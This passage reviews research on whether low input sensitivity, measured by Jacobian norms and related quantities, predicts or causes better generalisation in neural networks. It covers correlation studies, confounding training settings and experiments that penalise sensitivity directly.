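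Forouzesh and colleagues reported the strongest correlation. They trained AlexNet, VGG, ResNet18 and a small convolutional network, with varying numbers of channels and units, on part of CIFAR-10. The Pearson correlation between log output sensitivity (the variance of the change in the network's scores when noise is added to the input) and log test loss was 0.97.

They also offer a rough theoretical explanation:

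1. The expected squared error is the sum of a bias, a variance and a label-noise term. The variance says how much the predictions differ between training runs.
2. The training loss is close to zero and the labels are clean, so they neglect the bias and the noise.
3. They treat the weights as independent random numbers. The variance of the output is then proportional to the mean square of the input, and the response to input noise is proportional to the mean square of the noise, with the same factor in both cases.
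4. For overconfident classifiers, the cross-entropy is roughly the square root of half the squared error.

With sensitivity $S$, test loss $L$, and mean squares $\sigma_x^2$ for the input entries and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ for the noise entries, this gives

$$L \approx \sqrt{\frac12\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}\cdot S\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}} .$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope ½, and the measurements lie close to it.

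Differences in the scale of the scores alone would produce the same slope. If we multiply all of a network's scores by $\alpha$, $S$ is multiplied by $\alpha^2$. On a misclassified image with large scores, the cross-entropy is about the distance between the highest score and the correct class's score, so it is multiplied by about $\alpha$. Networks that make the same predictions but differ in scale would therefore lie on a line with slope ½ and have a correlation of 1. Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the outputs changes the loss and the sensitivity but not the accuracy.

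The scales in their experiment differed enormously. The logarithm of the test loss reached about 20, which means a loss in the hundreds of millions, while giving all ten classes equal probability gives a loss of only 2.3. Many of the networks started from weights with a variance of 1, which makes the scores grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{H/2}$ with every layer of $H$ units, or about 16 for 500 units.

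Sensitivity measured before training supports this reading. In networks that started from such weights, it correlated with the test loss after training at 0.98. An untrained network has learned nothing about images, so its sensitivity can depend only on its architecture, the scale of its weights and the inputs. In Forouzesh and colleagues' formula for random networks of $M$ layers, sensitivity is proportional to $(H/2)^M$. This is about 3.9 billion for four layers of 500 units and 3.8 billion for five layers of 165 units, and after training these two networks had the same sensitivity and the same test loss. The usual ways of choosing initial weights remove this dependence on width, so sensitivity before training cannot be used to compare networks of different widths.

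A comparison among VGG13, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet34 networks, with test accuracies of up to 87%, gave much weaker correlations with the test loss.

| Measure | Before the softmax | After the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Response to random noise | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Even the best of these accounts for only about 42% of the variance in the test loss. Forouzesh and colleagues conclude that one should measure sensitivity before the softmax, whereas Novak and colleagues found the Jacobian of the scores less predictive than that of the probabilities. The two results may be compatible, because the test loss depends on the scale of the scores and the accuracy gap does not. A measure that includes the scale therefore has an advantage in predicting the test loss, but includes irrelevant variation when used to predict the accuracy gap.

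In regression, the output scale matters because a prediction that is a thousand times too large is wrong. Forouzesh and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three to eight layers to predict Boston house prices, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the logarithms of sensitivity and test loss.

### Width and label noise

As a network gets wider, its test loss often rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the width at which the network can only just fit the training data. In Khromov and Singh's CIFAR-100 networks, the test loss, MLS, the sample-maximum Jacobian norm and the product bound all peaked at this threshold.

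A shared peak is more informative than a correlation between two quantities that both decline with width, because it is less likely to be a coincidence. Output scale could still have caused the peak, since a network that can barely fit its data may need extreme weights. But Khromov and Singh also saw the pattern with squared error, where a network that fits the targets cannot inflate its outputs on the training data.

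They support the link with an upper bound on the variance between networks that differ only in their random starting weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}\,f(x) \;\le\; 3\,\big(\bar C^2 + C_{\text{seed}}^2\big)\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 + \text{const} .$$

Here $C_{\text{seed}}$ is the average Lipschitz constant of the individual networks, and $\bar C$ is the Lipschitz constant of the function obtained by averaging their outputs. The outputs of two networks can differ at $x$ because they already differ at the zero input or because they diverge between zero and $x$, and the Lipschitz constants limit this divergence. The measured variance followed the trend of the bound across widths. However, low variance does not imply small Lipschitz constants, because the variance would also be zero if every run learned the same steep function.

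Khromov and Singh also shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained convolutional networks of different widths on them. At a given width, sensitivity first rose and then fell as the labels got noisier. They explain this with a simple case in which the label is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. If coin tosses replace all the labels, a network too small to memorise the random labels does best by predicting 0 everywhere, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of zero.

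Low sensitivity can mean that a network has failed to learn. Novak and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only networks that fit their training data. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues used only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for their VGG-11 networks.

The networks with the most parameters fitted random labels more smoothly than smaller ones did. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, a bound that falls as the number of parameters grows. But a network that fits random labels smoothly still cannot predict the labels of new images, so comparing networks by sensitivity is fair only when they were trained on the same labels. Forouzesh and colleagues similarly note that their own measure uses no labels and so cannot fully capture the effect of label noise on the test loss.

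### Sensitivity against sharpness

MacDonald and colleagues trained ResNet18 and VGG11 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared their sensitivity, measured by the Jacobian norm, with their sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The Jacobian norm correlated better than sharpness with the gap between training and test loss for every kind of regularisation they tried.

The clearest case is weight decay. Without it, ResNet18 reached almost zero training loss and almost zero sharpness after 90 epochs, but its Jacobian norm and generalisation gap were relatively large. With weight decay, the network ended in a sharper minimum and generalised better. Sharpness ranks the two networks wrongly because the curvature of the cross-entropy vanishes as the network becomes certain. MacDonald and colleagues used weight decay in all their other comparisons, so this flaw does not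 explain why sharpness did worse in those.

MacDonald and colleagues then tried label smoothing, data augmentation, mixup (which trains on weighted averages of pairs of images and their labels) and sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. All four reduced the Jacobian norm, at least at moderate strength, but only sharpness-aware minimisation reduced sharpness. With stronger mixup or augmentation, the Jacobian norm rose again and no longer followed the generalisation gap. They attribute this to measuring the Jacobian only at the original images, which make up a smaller share of the training data when more images are altered.

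Larger batches usually increased the sharpness, the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap together. A more serious exception arose at the largest learning rate, where ResNet18's Jacobian norm fell as batch size increased, while its generalisation gap grew. This happened on both datasets, but not with VGG11. MacDonald and colleagues suspect that the Jacobian varied more around the training points in these runs, so its norm at those points understated the network's Lipschitz constant. That variation is the unmeasured term $V_i$ in their generalisation theorem. If they are right, MLS would have the same weakness.

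Besides their 100 fully connected networks on FashionMNIST, Chen and colleagues trained 100 VGG-11 networks and 100 LeNets (small convolutional networks) on CIFAR-10. MLS and NMLS correlated positively with the generalisation gap in all three settings. Sharpness also correlated positively with the gap, but more strongly with MLS. In further runs, lower sharpness did not always lead to better test accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that sharpness controls how much a network compresses its inputs, and that other factors determine whether the compression improves generalisation.

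Chen and colleagues also question the usual reason for expecting flat minima to generalise. It assumes that the test loss is the training loss shifted sideways, and they see no principled reason to assume this. Suppose the training loss near its minimum is $\tfrac12 hw^2$, where $w$ is the distance along one weight and $h$ the curvature. If the test loss is the same curve shifted sideways by $s$, then at the training minimum it exceeds the training loss by $\tfrac12 hs^2$, which is smaller for flatter minima. If the test loss is instead the training loss plus some unrelated function, the gap is the value of that function at the minimum, which does not depend on $h$.

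Their comparison of 181 pretrained vision transformers covers sharpness and sensitivity but not test error, so it is not evidence about generalisation. It does show that sharpness can be a poor proxy for sensitivity when one compares different families of models. Even after the normalisation on which the correlation depends, the MobileViT models and two FastViT models lay far from the trend, on opposite sides of it.

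### Weight norms and broad benchmarks

Weight norms are easier to compute than Jacobians because they require no data, but they have a worse record as predictors of generalisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Yiding Jiang and colleagues, 2019) compared 40 measures on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. According to *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), that study found that PAC-Bayes measures and some sharpness measures correlated well with generalisation, while many traditional norm-based measures were less reliable. The 2026 paper also cites work from 2020 by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues showing that such results can depend strongly on the experimental conditions.

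The correlation between a weight-based measure and generalisation can change sign depending on which networks are compared. Forouzesh and colleagues mention the example of module criticality, which is based on how far the weights have moved from their starting values. It correlated positively with generalisation across different architectures but negatively across different widths of the same architecture.

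The names of the measures can also mislead. The path norm, another weight-based measure of complexity, takes too much computation to calculate exactly for large networks, so Nakai and colleagues replace it with the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms. This sum is the logarithm of the product of the norms, so if every layer is fully connected, it ranks networks exactly as the Frobenius-norm bound on the Lipschitz constant does. For the spectral norm of a convolutional layer, they reshape the kernel into a matrix, which can give a smaller value than the layer's true norm. Their results for the family of norm and margin measures were mixed.

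### Settings that change sensitivity and test error together

A high correlation between sensitivity and generalisation can come from a single training setting that affects both. For example, four networks might be trained with two learning rates and two batch sizes.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Sensitivity | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | small | 10 | 20% |
| low | large | 12 | 19% |
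| high | small | 2 | 9% |
| high | large | 3 | 8% |

The Pearson correlation between sensitivity and the generalisation gap is 0.96 across the networks. But at both learning rates, the more sensitive network has the smaller gap, so choosing the batch size with the lower sensitivity would give the larger gap.

Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by grouping networks that differ in only one setting and computing Kendall's rank correlation within each group. This correlation is the share of pairs that the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. They then averaged over the groups. In the example, the correlation is 1 for the groups that differ in learning rate and −1 for those that differ in batch size, so the average is 0.

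The scatter plots of Chen and colleagues pool networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes, both of which affect sharpness and MLS. The correlations in these plots could therefore partly reflect a pattern like the one in the example. Khromov and Singh's width experiment and the paired networks of Novak and colleagues are less prone to this problem because they change one thing at a time.

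Nakai and colleagues applied Jiang's approach to distribution shift, where the test data differ systematically from the training data. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with various optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes, dropout rates and amounts of weight decay, and tested them on artificially corrupted or perturbed images. Many measures ranked networks that differed in learning rate about as well as chance, or worse, but were more reliable when the networks differed in weight decay.

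They also tested each measure by using it to pick one network from each of 26 groups. They then compared the gap between that network's training accuracy and its accuracy on altered images with the gaps of the other networks in its group. The score is 0 if the chosen network has the smallest gap and 1 if it has the largest.

| Selection by | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by distance from the initial weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
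| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 |
| Accuracy on held-out clean images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |

The input-gradient norm is the measure in this table most similar to MLS, and it did as well as sharpness. But the intervals overlap with those for accuracy on clean images, which anyone with some held-out labelled data can compute. The input gradient of the loss also differs from the Jacobian because it shrinks as the network fits its training labels more confidently, and Nakai and colleagues included only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01, a threshold they did not fix in advance. A network that does badly on both kinds of images can also have a small gap, so a small gap does not imply good accuracy.

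### Differences the task needs

A common objection to smoothness as a goal is that a good network has to react to some small differences in its input. Chen and colleagues raise this objection with the example of a language model that must notice when a question asks for a different fact. They also point out that large learning rates lead to flatter minima but can severely hurt accuracy on data unlike the training data, as Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found in 2022.

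One reply is that a fair comparison includes only networks that fit their training data. Such a network already responds to every difference that the training labels require, so lower sensitivity means that it responds less to everything else. This works if the same distinctions matter for the test examples. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that compression should help when new inputs differ from the training inputs by something like noise, but may hurt when they differ in features that matter for the task. The corrupted images used by Nakai and colleagues are close to the first case, and a low input-gradient norm was among the best predictors of generalisation on them.

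A network can also be insensitive in most directions and stay sensitive in a few. Chen and colleagues track this with local dimensionality, which is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}$$

for the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the Jacobian, averaged over the samples. It equals the number of outputs if the network reacts equally strongly in that many directions, and 1 if it reacts in only one. For the Jacobian with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$ it is $50^2/2{,}050 \approx 1.22$. In their VGG-11 networks it fell as the training loss approached zero, which fits the idea that training keeps the directions the task needs and suppresses the rest. After that it changed unpredictably.

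MLS measures how steep the steepest direction is, but not what that direction represents. If every ship in the training set is on blue water, a network that relies on background colour and one that relies on hull shape can fit the images equally well and have the same MLS, but only the one that relies on hull shape will recognise a ship in a dry dock.

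## Experiments that reduce sensitivity directly

To get better evidence on whether low sensitivity itself improves generalisation, researchers train the same network twice on the same data, once with an extra loss term that penalises sensitivity, and compare the test errors. Comparing networks that also differ in other ways cannot isolate the effect of sensitivity. If low sensitivity were only a by-product of good generalisation, reducing sensitivity should not improve the test error.

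Changing a network's sensitivity always changes something else too. A penalty on sensitivity can shrink the output scores, slow the fitting of the training labels or change the size of the weights, and any of these could affect the test error.

### Penalising the gradient of the loss

Drucker and LeCun had slow computers and worked out the derivatives by hand, so they tested double backpropagation, their penalty on the loss's input gradient, only on small networks. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, applied the same penalty to modern networks. They show that for cross-entropy the input gradient is

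$$\nabla_x L = J^\top(p - y),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the scores, $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Take the matrix from the first section, with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$, and let the first class be correct. The gradient has length 2.55 when the network gives both classes 50%, but only 0.051 when it gives the correct class 99%. The penalty squares this length, so it is 2,500 times smaller in the second case although $J$ is the same.

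The penalty therefore shrinks as the network fits its data. Varga and colleagues suspect this makes its strength hard to tune. The best strength was 50 with 2,000 MNIST images, 1 with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 0.01 with all of CIFAR-10.

On 2,000 MNIST images, the penalty raised the test accuracy of a small convolutional network from 97.29% to 97.98%, cutting errors by about a quarter. Both versions also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In a separate test, accuracy rose with the strength of the penalty up to a threshold and then collapsed. Below the threshold, in networks that also had weight decay, a stronger penalty went with a larger sum of squared weights, so the gain in accuracy did not come from smaller weights.

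### Estimating the Jacobian norm with one backward pass

Sokolić and colleagues penalised the Jacobian itself. Their theory suggested penalising its squared spectral norm averaged over the training samples, which is close to the square of MLS. Differentiating that norm requires a singular value decomposition for every image, so they used the squared Frobenius norm instead. Computing the Frobenius norm still takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for each ImageNet image.

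A random projection removes that cost. Draw a random direction $v$ of length one in the space of the $k$ outputs. Then

$$\|J\|_F^2 = k\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\|v^\top J\|^2 .$$

The vector $v^\top J$ is the input gradient of a single number, $v\cdot f(x)$, so one backward pass computes it for any number of classes. For the example matrix, the estimate $2\|v^\top J\|^2$ lies between 10 and 90 depending on $v$, and its average is 50, the correct value.

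*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) shows that the variance of this estimate is at most $2(k-1)/(k+2)$ times the square of the true value, where $k$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, the standard deviation can be 1.22 times the true value, but averaging over a batch of 100 similar images reduces it to about 12%. On MNIST, networks trained with one random direction per image were almost identical in accuracy and Jacobian norm to networks trained with the exact penalty. Training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as much computation for a small MNIST network and about twice as much for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

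Varga and colleagues had used the same estimate and called it "spectral regularization", although it estimates the Frobenius norm. None of these experiments penalises MLS itself. If only the smaller singular values shrink, the Frobenius norm falls while the spectral norm stays the same.

### Small and large training sets

Sokolić and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two to four layers on 5,000, 20,000 and 50,000 images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10. They compared a Jacobian penalty with weight decay, using separate validation data to choose the strength of each. The Jacobian penalty did better in every comparison. On MNIST, a four-layer network trained on 20,000 images with the Jacobian penalty did as well as one trained on 50,000 with weight decay.

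Varga and colleagues trained a residual network on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The random-projection penalty raised its accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%, and double backpropagation raised it to 57.5%. With all 50,000 images plus shifted and flipped copies, the network reached 93.71% without a penalty. The random-projection penalty gave at best 93.74%, and stronger versions reduced accuracy to as low as 92.49%. Double backpropagation reached 94.14% at its best strength. The full-data figures each come from a single run, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

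Hoffman and colleagues compared several methods on a plain convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the Jacobian norm on the test images after training on the full set.

| Method | Accuracy, 300 training images | Accuracy, 50,000 training images | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 76.8% | 115 |
| Weight decay | 26.6% | 77.8% | 29 |
| Dropout | 31.4% | 80.7% | 184 |
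| Jacobian penalty | 30.0% | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 33.4% | 78.6% | 5.2 |

With the full training set, the Jacobian penalty cut the norm 29-fold and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Dropout raised the norm by 60% and gave the best accuracy. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a less sensitive network generalises better whatever the method. However, Hoffman and colleagues reused the penalty strength they had chosen for MNIST, which may be too high for CIFAR-10. The norm is also computed for the scores, so part of the difference between the rows may reflect their size.

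The penalty did better at improving robustness, which was the main aim. On MNIST, the penalised networks kept their accuracy under larger random and adversarial perturbations. Across the experiments, the penalty could typically double the distance needed to fool a network without losing much accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, in preliminary single runs, it helped against adversarial perturbations but made no visible difference for random noise.

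*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) gives a reason for the adversarial result: the training loss plus a Jacobian penalty is approximately an upper bound on the loss under a worst-case perturbation. In its MNIST experiments, smaller Jacobian norms improved accuracy on both clean and perturbed images.

Hoffman and colleagues also tested generalisation to new data, as distinct from robustness to perturbations, by evaluating MNIST-trained networks on USPS digits, which come from a different source. Accuracy was 80.4% without regularisation, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty and 83.3% with weight decay. The first two figures are within each other's margin of error. Combining all the methods gave 85.7%.

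### Sensitivity away from the training points

A penalty at the training points could in principle produce something like the coin-toss function, which is flat at every training point and steep elsewhere. Varga and colleagues tested whether training produces such functions. They fitted a ReLU network with five hidden layers to 100 noisy samples of $\sin 5x$ on the interval from −1 to 1. As the penalty grew, the fitted curve became smoother everywhere. The best penalty strength reduced the mean squared error on clean test points tenfold, and a strength about 300 times higher raised it to 120 times the unpenalised error.

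They also checked that the network could represent a step-like curve. They added a copy of each training point, shifted by 0.001 and with the same target, and the network fitted these pairs. So it could have learned flat steps around the points, but training with the penalty did not produce them.

One possible reason is that the penalty gives the biases of a ReLU network no gradient, because the Jacobian within each linear piece does not depend on them. The penalty flattens the existing pieces but puts no direct pressure on the boundaries between them, which would have to move to form a narrow flat step around each point. One-dimensional data with 100 points also leave little room between neighbours, so the result may not carry over to images.

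Sokolić and colleagues trained networks with normalised weights on 5,000 MNIST images, without a Jacobian penalty. Deeper networks had a lower maximum Jacobian norm over the training set and a higher one over the test set, yet they classified the test images more accurately. A penalty at the training points may therefore do little to limit the maximum sensitivity over the test images.

Other models do find degenerate solutions. In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026) study functions that are sums of products, with one factor for each input variable. Such a function can fit every training target and still have a tiny Dirichlet energy, which is the squared gradient integrated over the whole input cube. If each factor has a norm of 0.5, for example, a product of 100 factors has a norm of about $10^{-30}$. The function varies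 mostly close to the training points, in regions that take up almost no volume. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos therefore penalise the gradient only within small cubes around the training points.

A penalty at the points themselves fails on the coin-toss function, and a penalty averaged over the whole cube fails on these product functions. So whether a smoothness penalty works depends on the model and how it is trained, as well as on the quantity penalised.

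### Replacing a large learning rate with a penalty

Large learning rates usually give better generalisation than small ones. MacDonald and colleagues argue that this is because large rates tend to keep the Jacobian small during training. If they are right, adding a Jacobian penalty should make a network trained with a small learning rate generalise as well as one trained with a large rate.

They trained VGG11 and ResNet18 networks at a small constant learning rate for 90 epochs, with penalties of different strengths. Two unpenalised reference networks started at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001, and the higher rate was cut twice, to end at 0.001. Stronger penalties lowered both the Jacobian norm and the gap between training and test loss. A penalty on the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights, which other researchers had proposed, also lowered both. This fits the first-layer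 inequality, in which small weight gradients limit the input gradient.

This experiment starts from a known difference in generalisation and tries to reproduce it by changing sensitivity alone, so it is more informative than comparing accuracy with and without a penalty. But it measures the gap between training and test loss, which also shrinks when a penalty makes the network fit its training data less well. Some runs also had a small Jacobian norm but a large gap, which MacDonald and colleagues again attribute to the Jacobian varying too much around the training points.

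### Limiting each layer

Limiting each layer separately avoids computing the full Jacobian. In 2017 Yuichi Yoshida and Takeru Miyato proposed penalising the sum of the squared spectral norms of the weight matrices. Dherin and colleagues applied this penalty to ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that strengthening it lowered geometric complexity. In 2021 Henry Gouk and colleagues instead enforced a hard limit on each layer, projecting its weights back whenever they exceeded the limit. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos cite this work as evidence that Lipschitz control improves generalisation.

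Per-layer limits rule out functions that a limit on the whole Jacobian would allow. The function $|x|$ has a sensitivity of 1 everywhere except at zero. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with two weight matrices that each have a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$. The product of the two norms is 2, and no other choice of weights makes it smaller. If neither norm can exceed 1, the largest multiple of $|x|$ the network can represent is $\tfrac12|x|$. A penalty on the whole Jacobian is no larger for $|x|$ than for the straight line $x$.

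Hoffman and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that penalising the Jacobian of each layer restricts the network more than penalising the Jacobian from input to output. They cite several earlier papers in which layer-wise penalties reduced accuracy on clean data and improved robustness only slightly.

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, reports a more favourable result for a layer-wise penalty. Let $z_{l,b}$ be the input to unit $b$ of layer $l$, $W_{l,b}$ the row of weights leading into it and $\phi'$ the slope of the activation. The penalty is

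$$\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_b \phi'(z_{l,b})^2\,\|W_{l,b}\|^2 .$$

The inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's own Jacobian. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones, so the penalty is weight decay restricted to the active units. It shares a weakness of weight decay, in that it can be reduced without changing the function. In the running example, balancing the two units cuts the penalty by two thirds at the input $(1,1)$.

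Martnishn compared six methods in 960 training runs across four activations, eight datasets and five random starts. The networks were fully connected, with two or three hidden layers of 128 to 512 units. The noisy data included MNIST with 40% of its training labels corrupted and heart recordings obscured by random noise. Spectral normalisation rescales each weight matrix to impose a hard limit on its spectral norm.

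| Method | Clean data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise penalty (DREG) | 77.61% | 75.19% |
| Dropout | 77.56% | 74.86% |
| Weight decay | 77.47% | 74.55% |
| Penalty on the loss's input gradient | 77.41% | 74.61% |
| None | 77.39% | 74.42% |
| Spectral normalisation | 77.11% | 75.30% |

The differences were small. Across all the datasets, DREG beat no regularisation by a statistically significant 0.43 points, but its lead over dropout and spectral normalisation was not significant. Spectral normalisation was the least accurate method on clean data and the most accurate on noisy data, as one would expect if a hard limit on sensitivity makes the network less flexible but also less likely to fit noise.

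Martnishn concludes that DREG helps most when data are scarce. DREG's largest advantage, 1.29 points over the average of the other methods, was on MNIST with 3,500 training images, but that dataset also had the corrupted labels. On a set of 5,600 restaurant and shop reviews, DREG had no advantage.

The comparison also does not directly test layer-wise against whole-network control. The only whole-network penalty was on the loss's input gradient, and this penalty fades as the network fits its labels, unlike a penalty on the Jacobian of the scores. Varga and colleagues found that the two penalties can differ by almost two points on small CIFAR-10 samples.

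### Training choices that lower sensitivity without a penalty

Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2 and, separately, with batch sizes from 8 to 1,024. Higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. All of the networks reached zero training loss, so the lower sensitivity was not due to underfitting.

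Their explanation starts from a result on gradient descent with steps of a finite size $h$. Such training approximately follows the gradient of a modified loss,

$$L + \frac h4\,\|\nabla_\theta L\|^2 ,$$

so larger steps act like a penalty on the weight gradient of the loss. For cross-entropy, this extra term contains the squared weight gradients of the scores, each multiplied by the squared error $(p-y)^2$ for that class. Small weight gradients then limit the input gradients, as long as the weight matrices stay moderate. The argument also needs the gradients of different examples and classes not to cancel, and the factor $(p-y)^2$ goes to zero as the network fits its labels. The pressure on sensitivity should therefore be strongest early in training.

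The pattern held when Dherin and colleagues added momentum, and when they combined data augmentation, weight decay and a decreasing learning rate. The effect of batch size was unclear with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight.

Networks with standard initialisation start close to the zero function, with a geometric complexity near zero, and deeper networks start closer. Training therefore has to raise their sensitivity from a low level. Weight decay, the spectral-norm penalty and a penalty on the weight gradient of the loss all lowered the geometric complexity measured at peak test accuracy.

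Mislabelling up to a quarter of the training images also lowered sensitivity, even though wrong labels do not generally improve predictions. Lower confidence may explain part of this effect. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other nine classes. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network gives the labelled class a probability of 75%, which requires that class's score to exceed each of the others by $\ln 27 \approx 3.3$. With clean labels there is no such limit on the scores or their Jacobian.

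Dherin and colleagues also penalised geometric complexity directly. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, test accuracy rose with the strength of the penalty across five random starts. On CIFAR-10 they used only one random start for each strength, and they stopped the test before accuracy had peaked because the computation took too long.

In all these experiments except the last, sensitivity was one of many things that changed. The learning rate, for example, also affects which features a network learns first and how long it trains effectively. Jonas Geiping and colleagues came closer to isolating the mechanism when, as Dherin and colleagues note, they matched the accuracy of small-batch training using full batches and an explicit penalty similar to the extra term above. Their result supports the importance of small weight gradients, but it supports the importance of low input sensitivity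 only through the inequality that connects the two.

### Separating sensitivity from a penalty's side effects

The most obvious alternative explanation for the gains is that the penalties make the network less overconfident. Varga and colleagues also tested a method that penalises overconfident predictions without computing any Jacobian. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images it raised accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the random-projection penalty. On 2,000 MNIST images it added 0.18 points, double backpropagation added 0.50, and the two together added 0.68. The MNIST result suggests that the two methods work in different ways, but the CIFAR-10 result is consistent with a large shared effect.

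A penalty also adds a setting to tune, its strength. In the MNIST experiments, Varga and colleagues tuned it on 10,000 held-out images, five times as many as the network trained on. Someone with only 2,000 labelled images in total could not choose the strength so well.

A better experiment would raise or lower sensitivity to chosen levels. Penalties of the form $(\|J\|-K)^2$, already used to train image generators, push the norm of the Jacobian $J$ towards a target $K$ instead of towards zero. One could train networks with a large learning rate and use this penalty to hold their Jacobian norm at the level of networks trained with a small learning rate. If the better generalisation disappeared, lower sensitivity would be a likely reason for the benefit of large learning rates, but if it remained, something else would have to explain it. The comparison should use norms relative to the margin,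 since otherwise the network can meet the target by rescaling its scores.

Another useful control would apply the same penalty at random noise images instead of the training images. This would constrain the weights in a similar way without targeting the function near the data, so any gain that also appeared in the control could not come from lower sensitivity at the training points. To test claims about MLS in particular, the penalty should include the spectral norm, which power iteration can estimate with a few extra passes per image.

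The direction of the sensitivity also matters. In 1991 Patrice Simard and colleagues proposed TangentProp, which penalises the output's response only to selected changes in the input, such as a slight rotation of an image. Comparing it with an equally strong penalty on random directions would test whether generalisation improves because the network is less sensitive overall or because it is less sensitive to changes that do not affect the label.
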